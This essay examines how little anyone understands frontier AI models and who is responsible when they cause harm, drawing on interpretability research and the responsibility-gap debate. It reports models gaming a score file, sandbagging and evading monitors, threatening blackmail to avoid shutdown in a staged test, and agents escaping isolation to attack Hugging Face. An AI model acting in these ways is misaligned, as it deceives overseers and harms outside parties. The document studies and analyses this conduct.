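Developers do not program a model line by line, so its behaviour is hard to explain. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses one word over another, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He quotes his colleague Chris Olah's description of such systems as "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the broad kind of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis. They cannot predict the exact structure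 that results, and they find it hard to explain afterwards.

Interpretability is the study of that structure. Early researchers found single neurons in image models that responded to cars or to wheels. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to many unrelated words and concepts. Researchers then learned to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to one concept. One feature stands for hedging or hesitating, and another for music that expresses discontent. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet has a billion, the 30 million would be about three percent.

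To explain an output, researchers need to go beyond listing concepts and trace how features act on one another, in groups they call circuits. When a user asks a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the feature for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. When Amodei wrote the essay, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

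Anthropic's researchers went further in July 2026 with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They introduce a tool called the Jacobian lens. A model passes text through a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. The lens measures how a small change in that list would change the numbers from which the model produces its words:

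J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer for the same position or a later one. E is an average over positions and a thousand sample texts. Multiplying a new list from layer ℓ by J_ℓ converts it to the form used at the last layer, where researchers can read off which words it makes more likely. They get a ranked list of words for each layer, and many of these words never appear in the model's output.

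Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same work, describes how the researchers tested whether these words affect the model's output. They gave a model an unfinished sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the model's processing, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Their account implies this result, which is good evidence that they understand that part of the mechanism.

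However, the patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and only a few dozen concepts are present at a time. The lens handles concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly unintelligible in roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers believe it captures the underlying structure "only approximately and incompletely". When they deleted the patterns, the model still wrote fluently and found facts in a passage about as well as before, but its ability to reason in several steps fell almost to zero. In another experiment, they showed a model a Spanish text and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named the language as French, but when they asked it to continue the text, it did so in fluent Spanish. The lens therefore seems to show much of the model's deliberate reasoning but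 little of its routine processing, so it might never show a wrong dose that the model reproduces from habit.

There is some evidence that tools like this can find problems. During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false values. But the edit was visible in the file, so this case shows only that the lens can confirm what people already know. Amodei describes a harder test, in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others had to find it. More than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. Nobody can yet trace how most of a frontier model's outputs arise, so the answer to question 2 is mostly missing, and the pieces that exist are spread among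 specialists.

### What it can do at its best

A capability test is a set of tasks with answers that people or software can check. Testers run the model on each task and report the share it gets right. The result holds only for the set-up tested, and the set-up can matter a great deal. DeepSeek tested its larger model on 869 search questions in two set-ups. In one, the model searched for itself, using its tools about 16 times per question on average. In the other, a conventional system fetched material for it. The model gave the better answer to 61.7 percent of the questions when it searched for itself and to 18.3 percent when it relied on the conventional system, with ties on the rest. A tester who had tried only the conventional system would have underrated the model. DeepSeek also found that its smaller model matched the larger one fairly closely on reasoning when it had more time to work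 on each problem. Users also keep inventing new set-ups after release, which earlier tests cannot cover.

Tests can also make a model look better than it is. If the corpus included the test questions, the model may score well from memory, so the missing information on this overlap matters beyond question 1.

A low score can also mislead because a model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitoring. Because the testers provoked this behavior, the result isn't evidence that Astra sandbags in ordinary tests, but it does remove one reason to be confident that a low score reflects low ability.

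OpenAI also concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, can discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company was able to use that finding to strengthen its protections before release. For a dangerous ability like this one, the responsible person may only need to know that the model has it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that how and why models acquire new capabilities and behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Knowledge about question 3 is spread among specialists who test for different abilities, and they know the least a model can do but not the most.

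### Whether it behaves in use as in tests

People may not be using the model that the developer tested, because customers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own data. Fine-tuning can change far more of a model's behavior than anyone intended. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on examples of code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley's team discovered the effect by accident.

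Others have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, and even with data that contained harmful examples by mistake. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that the studies point to a simple internal cause. In one study, researchers extracted a single pattern, or direction, from the internal activity of a fine-tuned model with 14 billion parameters (the numerical values that make up a model). When they added this direction to the normal model, up to 50 percent of its answers were misaligned, and removing it from the fine-tuned model removed the misalignment.

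Li and colleagues doubt that this holds in general. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. Removing the direction they had found in the first copy from the second made misaligned answers more common. Removing the second copy's own direction made them less common, as the simple account predicts.

Li and colleagues also tested whether they could have predicted the effect. They took six models before any harmful fine-tuning, recorded the internal activity that the harmful training examples produced, and averaged it. They then measured how far each of 822 test questions lay from that average. After they fine-tuned the models, another model graded how harmful the answers were from 0 to 100. Questions closer to the training examples tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the average rank correlation between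 distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. For the models before harmful fine-tuning, it was −0.07. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that internal activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores after it. The form of the data also mattered, as the rate of misaligned answers changed markedly when Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice.

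This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that a developer could have predicted the effect from scratch. Someone can use the correlation to predict which questions will bring out the worst answers once she has harmful data and suspects that the harm might spread. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores within small groups of questions, which smooths out surprising results on individual ones, and their models were a small fraction of the size of DeepSeek's larger model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. Still, the models contained the relevant information before fine-tuning, and nobody had looked for it. The tracing condition requires someone in a position to understand what a system may do. A developer today is arguably in that position with respect to this risk, whereas Betley's team probably wasn't at the time of the accident.

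Even a test that closely resembles real use is poor evidence if the model reacts to signs of being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that evaluation awareness could undermine the institute's own simulations of real use.

Models seem able to recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) had 12 models judge whether records of AI activity came from a test or from real use, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, and the frontier models also scored well above chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with a score above 0.7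 at the best layer. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model had so often written that it was being tested.

A model might recognise a test without behaving differently, so Anthropic's researchers investigated whether recognition affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour. In a staged scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened to blackmail him, but Sonnet 4.5 never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This is the best evidence that good behaviour on a test can depend on recognising the test. But it comes from one rather contrived scenario, and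 switching off a model's ability to tell fiction from fact may have affected more than its suspicion that it was being tested.

A realistic test isn't always possible. The AI Security Institute's testers point out that many of the risks they care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model given such a task could reasonably infer from the task alone that it is being tested, and the testers think this may be unavoidable.

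Developers can also monitor a model while it works by checking its chain of thought, the intermediate steps that many current models write out before they answer, for signs of trouble. OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers asked it to perform certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and says it has found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

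OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. That is encouraging, but a drop in flags is weaker evidence of better behaviour if the model is also harder to monitor.

For a familiar, low-stakes task, a tester can nearly answer question 4, because her tests can closely match how the model will be used. For high-stakes tasks that no model has yet performed, no one has the answer, and adding testers does not help.

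### What effects it will have where people use it

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote as the company introduced Astra that "no one fully understands the consequences of this", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The remark is weak evidence by itself, since a chief executive launching a product has reasons to make it sound momentous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* provides stronger support. It notes that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remain limited for most risks, and that the effects of a given level of capability depend on where and how people use it and how others respond. The report also warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results on standard tests cannot by themselves reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

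Some of the missing information can be learned only through use. Amodei writes that there are a huge number of possible ways to trick a model into giving out dangerous information, and that developers can discover each one only in practice. Other effects come from several systems working together, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, during a test.

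People learn the effects of a use once it has gone on for some time. A translation agency may know how often a model garbles contracts, and its rival may know the same about medical leaflets, without either telling the developer. The developer sees more of the model's overall use, especially now that OpenAI monitors every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, but it sees little of what happens after people receive the output. Understanding of established uses is therefore spread among many people, and nobody understands the uses that people will invent after release.

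### Whether the lack is permanent

Nobody needs to hold 1.6 trillion parameters in her head to understand a frontier model, though the impossibility of doing so seems the most obvious reason to expect permanent ignorance. Amodei mentions economies and snowflakes as things that people understand by their principles and not in detail. A modest example for models is the distance that Li and colleagues measured, a single number for each question that predicts a good deal about harmful answers without anyone tracing a circuit. If researchers can find more regularities of this kind, size will matter much less.

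A more serious difficulty is that each model is replaced by the next. Much of what researchers learn concerns one model, and some of it stops holding even when the training data changes, as the failed removal of the misalignment direction shows. OpenAI could monitor Sol's reasoning better than it can monitor Astra's. Developers tend to publish less about training data with each release. But methods last longer than findings. Computing the Jacobian lens for a new model takes a thousand sample texts, and Anthropic has released code for doing this on other models.

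Whether the methods can improve fast enough is uncertain. In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would become an MRI-like tool that reliably diagnoses problems even in very advanced models, but he worried that AI was advancing too quickly to allow that much time. Someone deciding about a release this year can't yet rely on such a tool. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment, wrote that auditing models for alignment "is starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

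Developers' design choices could also make models harder to understand. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped design that sends the model's internal results through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its work without writing anything down. Several safety experts told the magazine they feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. If a standard could help, how well people understand these models depends at least partly on what developers decide to build.

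AI systems now do some of the research too, which lets researchers cover more material but can leave them with findings nobody has checked. Researchers already use a model to describe what millions of features mean, because there are far too many for people to label, but a list of unchecked labels gives nobody much understanding. In the study by Li and colleagues, a model graded all the answers, and people checked 200 of them. The two sets of grades had a correlation of about 0.6, which is good enough for averages over many questions but not for trusting a single grade. Islam and Zaman had a model draft the scores for their audit and then checked every one themselves, which was feasible because there were only 984. After the Hugging Face attack, the outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as Axios reports.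 If AI systems design later models as well as study them, people may understand those models less even as the research produces more answers.

Limiting what a model does can help people understand its use sooner than better tools can. Suppose an insurance company uses a model only to sort incoming letters into six trays. The staff can test it on last year's letters, which closely resemble this year's. They know in advance that its only possible error is putting a letter in the wrong tray, and a clerk can check the trays each evening. The manager doesn't know which mechanism sorts the letters, but she can answer every question that matters for this use. If the company lets the same model write replies and pay claims, she loses most of that knowledge, although the model hasn't changed.

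The lack of understanding is probably temporary, and for a narrow use it may already be gone. But for a frontier model on general release, the questions that can't be answered today will probably still be unanswered when its successor replaces it. The table shows the state of understanding for a general release in late 2026.

| Question | What people can find out | Who has the answer | What is missing |
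|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What went into its training? | Sources, proportions and filters | Perhaps one person in outline; dispersed in detail | Possibly the full overlap with tests |
| 2. Which internal mechanisms produce its outputs? | Many concepts and a few circuits | Specialists, each with a small part | How most outputs arise |
| 3. What can it do at its best? | A minimum for each ability tested | Dispersed among testers | The maximum |
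| 4. Does it behave in use as in tests? | Its behaviour in familiar, low-stakes tasks | Testers of those tasks | Its behaviour in high-stakes tasks that no model has yet performed |
| 5. What effects will it have where people use it? | The effects of established uses | Dispersed among users and the developer | The effects of new uses, and of several systems together |

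## Responsibility when nobody understood the system

If a frontier model causes serious unintended harm because of something nobody understood about it, the single-understander requirement implies that nobody is responsible for the harm. Philosophers have disputed a very similar conclusion since 2004.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that it is fair to hold a person responsible for something only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. Candles come without a manual, but everyone knows how they work. A man who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible,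 because nobody expects a candle to explode.

Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement by changing their own rules while they work. One of his examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible for it. He expects more such cases because he thinks society can't do without these machines.

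This argument fits frontier models imperfectly. Their weights usually stay fixed while people use them, so most don't rewrite their own rules as the lift does. But Matthias also says that nobody can look inside a trained neural network to see what information it holds or, more importantly, what it lacks. That still describes frontier models fairly well.

Two of Matthias's own remarks weaken his conclusion. In the first, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society shares the cost of such accidents, for example through taxes and insurance. He isn't troubled by this, so the lack of a responsible person can't be alarming in itself. In a footnote about the lift, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts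 of this type without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but for a frontier model it is arguably the main point, because releasing the model is the decision that a person most clearly made.

### Whether there is a gap at all

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the replies to Matthias by whether they deny the gap, accept it without much concern, or worry about it. Daniel Tigard denies it in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarizes Tigard's argument that there is no gap in either of two cases. If people can trace the harm to a human being, that person is responsible. If they can't, blame has no fitting target and the demand for one is misplaced.

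The claim about misplaced demands is right about lightning but less convincing about a product. When a hospital's new program sends a patient home and she dies, her family will ask who decided to use the program and why. That question makes sense even if nobody is ever found to be at fault. So Tigard's argument depends heavily on which human decisions people can trace a harm to.

*Find the Gap* argues that people routinely act without full knowledge or control, and that if this were enough to cancel responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. A manager, for example, has to answer for much of what her staff say to customers, though she doesn't control it. On this view, responsibility is a set of social practices, which are justified because they help people become more responsible agents. This gives a reason to hold developers responsible even when they don't fully meet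 the usual conditions of knowledge and control. The reason is weaker when they could not have prevented the harm, since they would have little to learn from being blamed.

Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur but thinks they need not concern us much. His reason, as Champagne quotes it in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, is that a manufacturer, programmer or operator whose negligence, recklessness or malice led to the harm "clearly is blameworthy". On this view, a gap can arise only where nobody was careless or malicious. Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, as a calamity is, so nobody can admit that one exists and remain indifferent. He adds that it is wrong to call the makers of a truly autonomous robot negligent, because nothing links them to its particular decisions.

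The objection about definitions settles little. Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that some harms have nobody to blame, which is true of many accidents. The objection about causes is more serious, but it depends on a very strong idea of autonomy. Champagne says that only autonomy in a "strict free-will-like version" produces responsibility gaps. A frontier model without free will can still recommend the wrong dose because of a pattern in its training data, and the people who chose the data are among the causes. Champagne also grants that people can refuse to release autonomous robots, or demand moral answerability from those who release them.

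### Releasing a system in known ignorance

Suppose the head of a company is deciding whether to release a medical chatbot. She knows that nobody has tested it on patients who have two illnesses at once, and that nobody can predict what it would tell them. She knows bad advice could kill, and that a proper test would take a month. She approves the release because a competitor is about to launch. A man with heart disease and diabetes follows the chatbot's advice and dies.

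She did not understand the system, but this hardly counts in her favour, because she knew it and could have waited. The argument against her doesn't depend on how the chatbot works. Its premise is that a person is responsible for exposing others to a risk if she knew that nobody could answer a question that mattered for their safety, could have waited or limited the use, and went ahead without a good enough reason.

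This also answers Matthias's point about control. An officer who can choose not to deploy a weapon controls whether it harms anyone that day, even if she can't control what it does once deployed. Sparrow, who opposes using autonomous weapons in war, agrees that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse her. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he compares a weapon that is merely unpredictable to long-range artillery, where the commanding officer remains responsible for the decision to fire. He thinks a responsibility gap arises only when a weapon's autonomy amounts to more than unpredictability.

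Alexandra Frye gives the argument a practical form in *Black Boxes, Clear Duties*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. She borrows the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between conscious ignorance, which covers what people know they don't know, and opaque ignorance, which covers what they can't yet imagine. Companies know that these systems can't reliably explain particular decisions, that they do badly when the world differs from their training data, and that chatbots confidently make things up. Frye argues that this conscious ignorance gives companies a duty to anticipate the resulting harms, monitor for them and respond to them.

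Nearly all the gaps in understanding that researchers have mapped are conscious ignorance in Wilholt's sense. A developer that releases a frontier model without knowing how it behaves in unfamiliar high-stakes tasks is aware of that gap. Anyone who says that nobody understands these models and then releases one is therefore on notice, so the lack of understanding does not mean that nobody is responsible.

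### What blame for a risk leaves out

Under this argument, people are to blame only when their reasons for going ahead were not good enough, and sometimes their reasons are good. Danaher discusses hospital managers who hand a hard decision about resources to a machine, which then goes wrong. Ezio Di Nucci holds that the managers remain fully responsible for the outcome, because they would have been responsible if they had decided themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be fully justified and blameless even when the machine's decision is not. His reply seems right about blame. If the managers chose a well-tested system after careful thought and one of its odd choices harms a patient, the harm is not due to any fault of theirs.

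Even when a developer is at fault, the fault lies in taking a risk. Suppose two developers skip the same test on similar models, and one model injures forty people while the other, by luck, injures nobody. Many philosophers would say that the developers deserve equal blame because they were equally reckless. On that view, the injuries add nothing to the blame the unlucky developer deserves, and the injured people may reasonably feel that nobody is to blame for their injuries in particular. Other philosophers accept that outcomes, and therefore luck, affect how much blame people deserve.

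The mismatch between fault and harm grows with the size of the harm. Suppose that skipping a test adds a one-in-a-million chance of a failure that would kill a thousand people. The expected number of deaths from skipping it is one thousandth, as if the developer had exposed one stranger to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. That is a serious wrong, but one of ordinary size. If the failure happens, the number of deaths is a million times the expected number, and blame in proportion to the fault would leave nearly all of the disaster unaccounted for. Nobody can supply a figure like one in a million for a frontier model, so people will also disagree about how reckless the developer was.

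Several people usually share the decision as well. Suppose a release committee of five votes unanimously for release. Each member can truthfully say that the release would have gone ahead without her vote. The engineer who knew which tests were missing had no vote, and the members relied on a summary that omitted them. The weapons case has the same split, since the programmers know the limits and the commanders make the decision. Each person's share of the fault may be small, and the shares together need not match the harm.

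People who knowingly take risks with a poorly understood system are therefore responsible for something when it does harm, but it doesn't follow that someone is to blame for every harm.

### Accepting responsibility without fault

The gap in responsibility depends on what people wanted from a responsible person. Danaher describes a European Commission report on autonomous vehicles that distinguishes five things that might be missing: someone to give a public account, someone to blame, someone to pay damages, someone with a duty to prevent harm, and someone who habitually takes responsibility. When the risk was justified, nobody is to blame, and perhaps nobody should be, but the victims may still want an account and compensation.

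One remedy is for someone to volunteer to take the blame. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a person can do this before a robot acts, and Maximilian Kiener has argued that a person can also do it afterward. Neither proposal requires the volunteer to understand the machine. Champagne now stresses that any pressure on developers must come before release, because afterward they can excuse themselves by pointing to the missing causal link. He expects companies to put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences for whatever happens.

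It isn't obvious that people can make themselves blameworthy by agreeing to be. A father who says "I'll take responsibility" for a window that his daughter broke owes the neighbour an apology and the price of the glass, but he does not become the person who broke it. Volunteering therefore seems better at making someone owe an explanation and compensation than at making them guilty. Accepting responsibility in advance is fair only if the person who accepts it can also refuse the release. Otherwise, a company could find an employee willing to sign for a system she has no power to stop, and she would be a scapegoat. Danaher cites Madeleine Elish's term for a similar unfairness, "moral crumple zones", in which the human user of an automated system takes the blame for failures that its owners and controllers were better placed to prevent.

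Kiener's other idea, strict moral answerability, doesn't depend on anyone volunteering. Baum and colleagues apply it to AI agents. As in law, "strict" means that a person can be answerable without having been malicious, reckless or negligent. "Answerable" means that certain other people have the power to demand a justification from her, and that she must then respond.

In their running example, an AI agent handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. Over a week, the agent declines a student's requests for supervision because it ranks them below urgent business. The leader never saw the messages and could not have followed the dozens of items the agent handled every hour. The student is still entitled to demand an answer from her, even if she cannot reconstruct what the agent weighed. She can argue that the ranking was correct, or admit that her instructions were wrong and explain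 why it would be unfair to blame her for that. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, or say that her role did not require her to prevent such harm. If none of these replies is true, she owes the student an acknowledgement or an apology.

David Shoemaker's account of answerability poses the main difficulty. On his view, a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what she did. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, she had no such opportunity. Kiener replies that an earlier chance to take precautions against that type of harm is also an opportunity. The group leader had that chance when she wrote her instructions and each time she reviewed the agent's work. A person who takes a precaution is already responding to the reasons against the harm, so she meets Shoemaker's condition even if she did not expect the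 particular harm.

This reply is persuasive for the group leader because her role limits what she must guard against. She knows that confidential drafts and neglected students are the sort of thing that can go wrong. The role of a general-purpose model's developer sets no comparable limits. If nobody had imagined the type of harm that occurs, which is opaque ignorance in Wilholt's sense, it is doubtful that anyone had a chance to take precautions against it. The developer could have chosen not to release the model, but if that always counts as a missed precaution, every inventor is responsible for every harm their invention causes. Frye, drawing on the work of the business ethicist Daryl Koehn, suggests that when nobody could have foreseen the harm, we should judge the company less harshly, but it must still repair the damage quickly, communicate openly, pay fair compensation and change whatever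 allowed the harm to happen.

Strict answerability deals better with shared decisions. Baum and colleagues reject the view that responsibility is like a pie, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for the others. If the group leader's instructions were sensible and the agent's developer built it badly, both may have to answer in full for the same harm. On that principle, each member of the release committee would owe the victims a complete answer, even if the harm would have happened without her. But Baum and colleagues develop their account for a single person who supervises agents, and they say it needs further work before it covers several human deciders or an institution. A frontier developer is an institution with several deciders, so their analysis does not cover the case that matters most here.

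They also say that answerability leaves open who must pay. They warn that written instructions and inspection records can end up giving an appearance of control that nobody exercises. A bereaved family could receive a thorough, honest and well-documented answer and still feel that it had got rather little.

### From a gap to a prohibition

If some responsibility gap remains, the argument against deployment still needs the moral premise that a lack of responsible people is a reason not to deploy. The best-known support for such a premise is Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*, which concerns atrocities that would normally count as war crimes.

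The premise is strongest in war, because soldiers have a permission to kill that nobody else has, and it is natural to think that this permission requires somebody to answer for its abuse. A chatbot that drafts letters needs no such permission. People already accept many activities, such as mountain railways and new medicines, in which someone may die through nobody's fault. Sparrow also exempts weapons that are merely unpredictable, so his argument does not apply to a frontier model just because nobody understands it.

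A prohibition can also do harm. One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for poor rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in return. Requiring a pathologist to confirm each result would defeat the program's purpose. If a government bans the program because nobody would be responsible for its false alarms, some patients will die of cancers that the program would have found, and it seems wrong to prefer those deaths just because they already happen.

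Danaher goes further and argues that some responsibility gaps are worth having. He has in mind what he calls tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and whatever a person does leaves a moral stain, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. People cope by pretending that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it themselves and living with the consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the distress. Machines feel no distress, as far as anyone can tell, so delegating the choice to one could relieve everybody. But the relief disappears if people then blame whoever delegated the choice as they would have blamed the doctor.

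Danaher restricts his argument to tragic choices and warns that people who delegate too much may lose their capacity for moral judgement. He also discusses "agency laundering", in which a company hides its part in a harm behind a machine. Critics accuse Facebook of this over an advertising system that helped target antisemitic adverts. Danaher replies that organisations should deliberate openly before they delegate, and that social insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harms.

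Danaher's most important condition here is that people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs. To be that confident, they need to know a lot about the system's effects. Danaher therefore welcomes a lack of blame for hard choices that a well-tested system makes, but he doesn't support releasing a system whose effects nobody can predict.

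So neither Sparrow nor Danaher settles the general case. Most of what people lose through a responsibility gap is prevention, an explanation and compensation for the injured, rather than blame itself. Public insurance can provide the compensation, and testing rules can prevent some of the harm. The more of this a society provides, the less the gap adds to the objection that the system is dangerous. Where a society provides none of it, the moral premise looks much stronger.

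### When it pays not to know

If understanding is what makes a person responsible, people can avoid responsibility by not finding out. Suppose two companies release similar models. Before release, one tests for a rare but dangerous failure, finds signs of it and makes a partial repair. The other never runs the test. If both models later fail, the first company's own report will be the best evidence against it, while the second can say that it did not know about the problem.

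In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of tort suits, in which injured people seek compensation, to discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on those developers to discover such risks. He thinks no change to the liability rules can adequately solve the problem, so he calls for regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts making sure that developers investigate properly.

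Moral judgment is slightly better than the courts here, since ignorance doesn't excuse someone who deliberately avoided finding out. But outsiders often won't be able to tell whether somebody avoided a test or nobody thought of it. Strict answerability reduces the temptation to stay ignorant, because a person must answer whether or not she knew. Some temptation remains, because innocent ignorance still excuses a person from blame.

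The single-understander requirement makes the incentive worse if it is a condition on responsibility, because a company could then escape responsibility by making sure that no single person understood the whole system. For a frontier model, that takes no effort. Making the requirement a condition on permission has the opposite effect, since a company must then find or train somebody who understands a model before releasing it. Anyone attracted to the requirement because it might prevent harm therefore has a reason to make it a condition on permission.

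### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had not offered the agents to any customer, so a rule that applied only to public release would not have covered the harm.

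The set-up gives some idea of what the people who ran the test knew. They wanted to learn how well the agents could attack computer systems, and they intended to isolate the agents. Isolation helps keep a test fair, but anyone who runs a hacking test must know that it also protects outsiders. An attack on something outside the test was therefore a foreseeable type of harm, and specific enough to suggest a precaution. It was much harder to foresee that hundreds of agents would cooperate in the attack.

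The testers could therefore plead ignorance only if blame required them to foresee a mass attack specifically. If foreseeing the general type of harm is enough, whether they were at fault depends on how good the isolation was, given what they knew the agents might do. An outside engineer could judge that even though no one fully understood how the agents made decisions.

Investigators later read the agents' written reasoning. According to Axios, one agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but also that the task was impossible, that its peers were attacking and that it should continue. Even with this record, Hugging Face can't claim damages from an agent or ask it to run its next test more carefully, though Tigard allows that some kinds of responsibility may suit some machines. The record would be more useful under a rule Ramakrishnan proposes, which would let the injured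 party take the developer to a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime.

OpenAI answered for the attack as a company, though not at once. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for several days it did not know that it owed an explanation. OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, later published a technical report, and slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened its security. Frye's view calls for these kinds of response after an unexpected harm. Under strict answerability, particular people would also have to answer, such as whoever approved the test and whoever designed the isolation.

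OpenAI owes Hugging Face an explanation whether or not anyone at OpenAI understood the agents, but that explanation may be weak because the outside investigators had to leave much of their analysis to AI agents. METR concluded that the attacking agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, and less to steal the answers. That may well be right, but a conclusion about why 700 agents acted as they did is only as reliable as the checking behind it. Hugging Face may end up with a fairly good record of what the attacking agents did and a much less certain account of why.

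## What laws and company policies ask a named person to understand

An answerable person must explain and justify a decision, whether or not she understands the system in detail. Someone else may understand it best. When a city closes a bridge, the head of the transport department answers the press's questions, although the engineer who found the crack probably knows more about the problem. The single-understander requirement gives both roles to one person, but most of the rules that now apply to AI don't.

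### The overseer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses credit. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider (the company that supplies the system) to enable the people who oversee it to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. The provider must also enable them to spot anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system.

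These duties require a person to understand the system's effects. The duty to interpret the output comes closest to requiring an understanding of mechanism, since the article mentions interpretation tools, but its aim is a correct reading of the result. An overseer of hiring software needs to know that a score of 80 means "resembles people we hired before" and not "80 percent likely to do the job well", but she doesn't need to know which part of the network produced the score.

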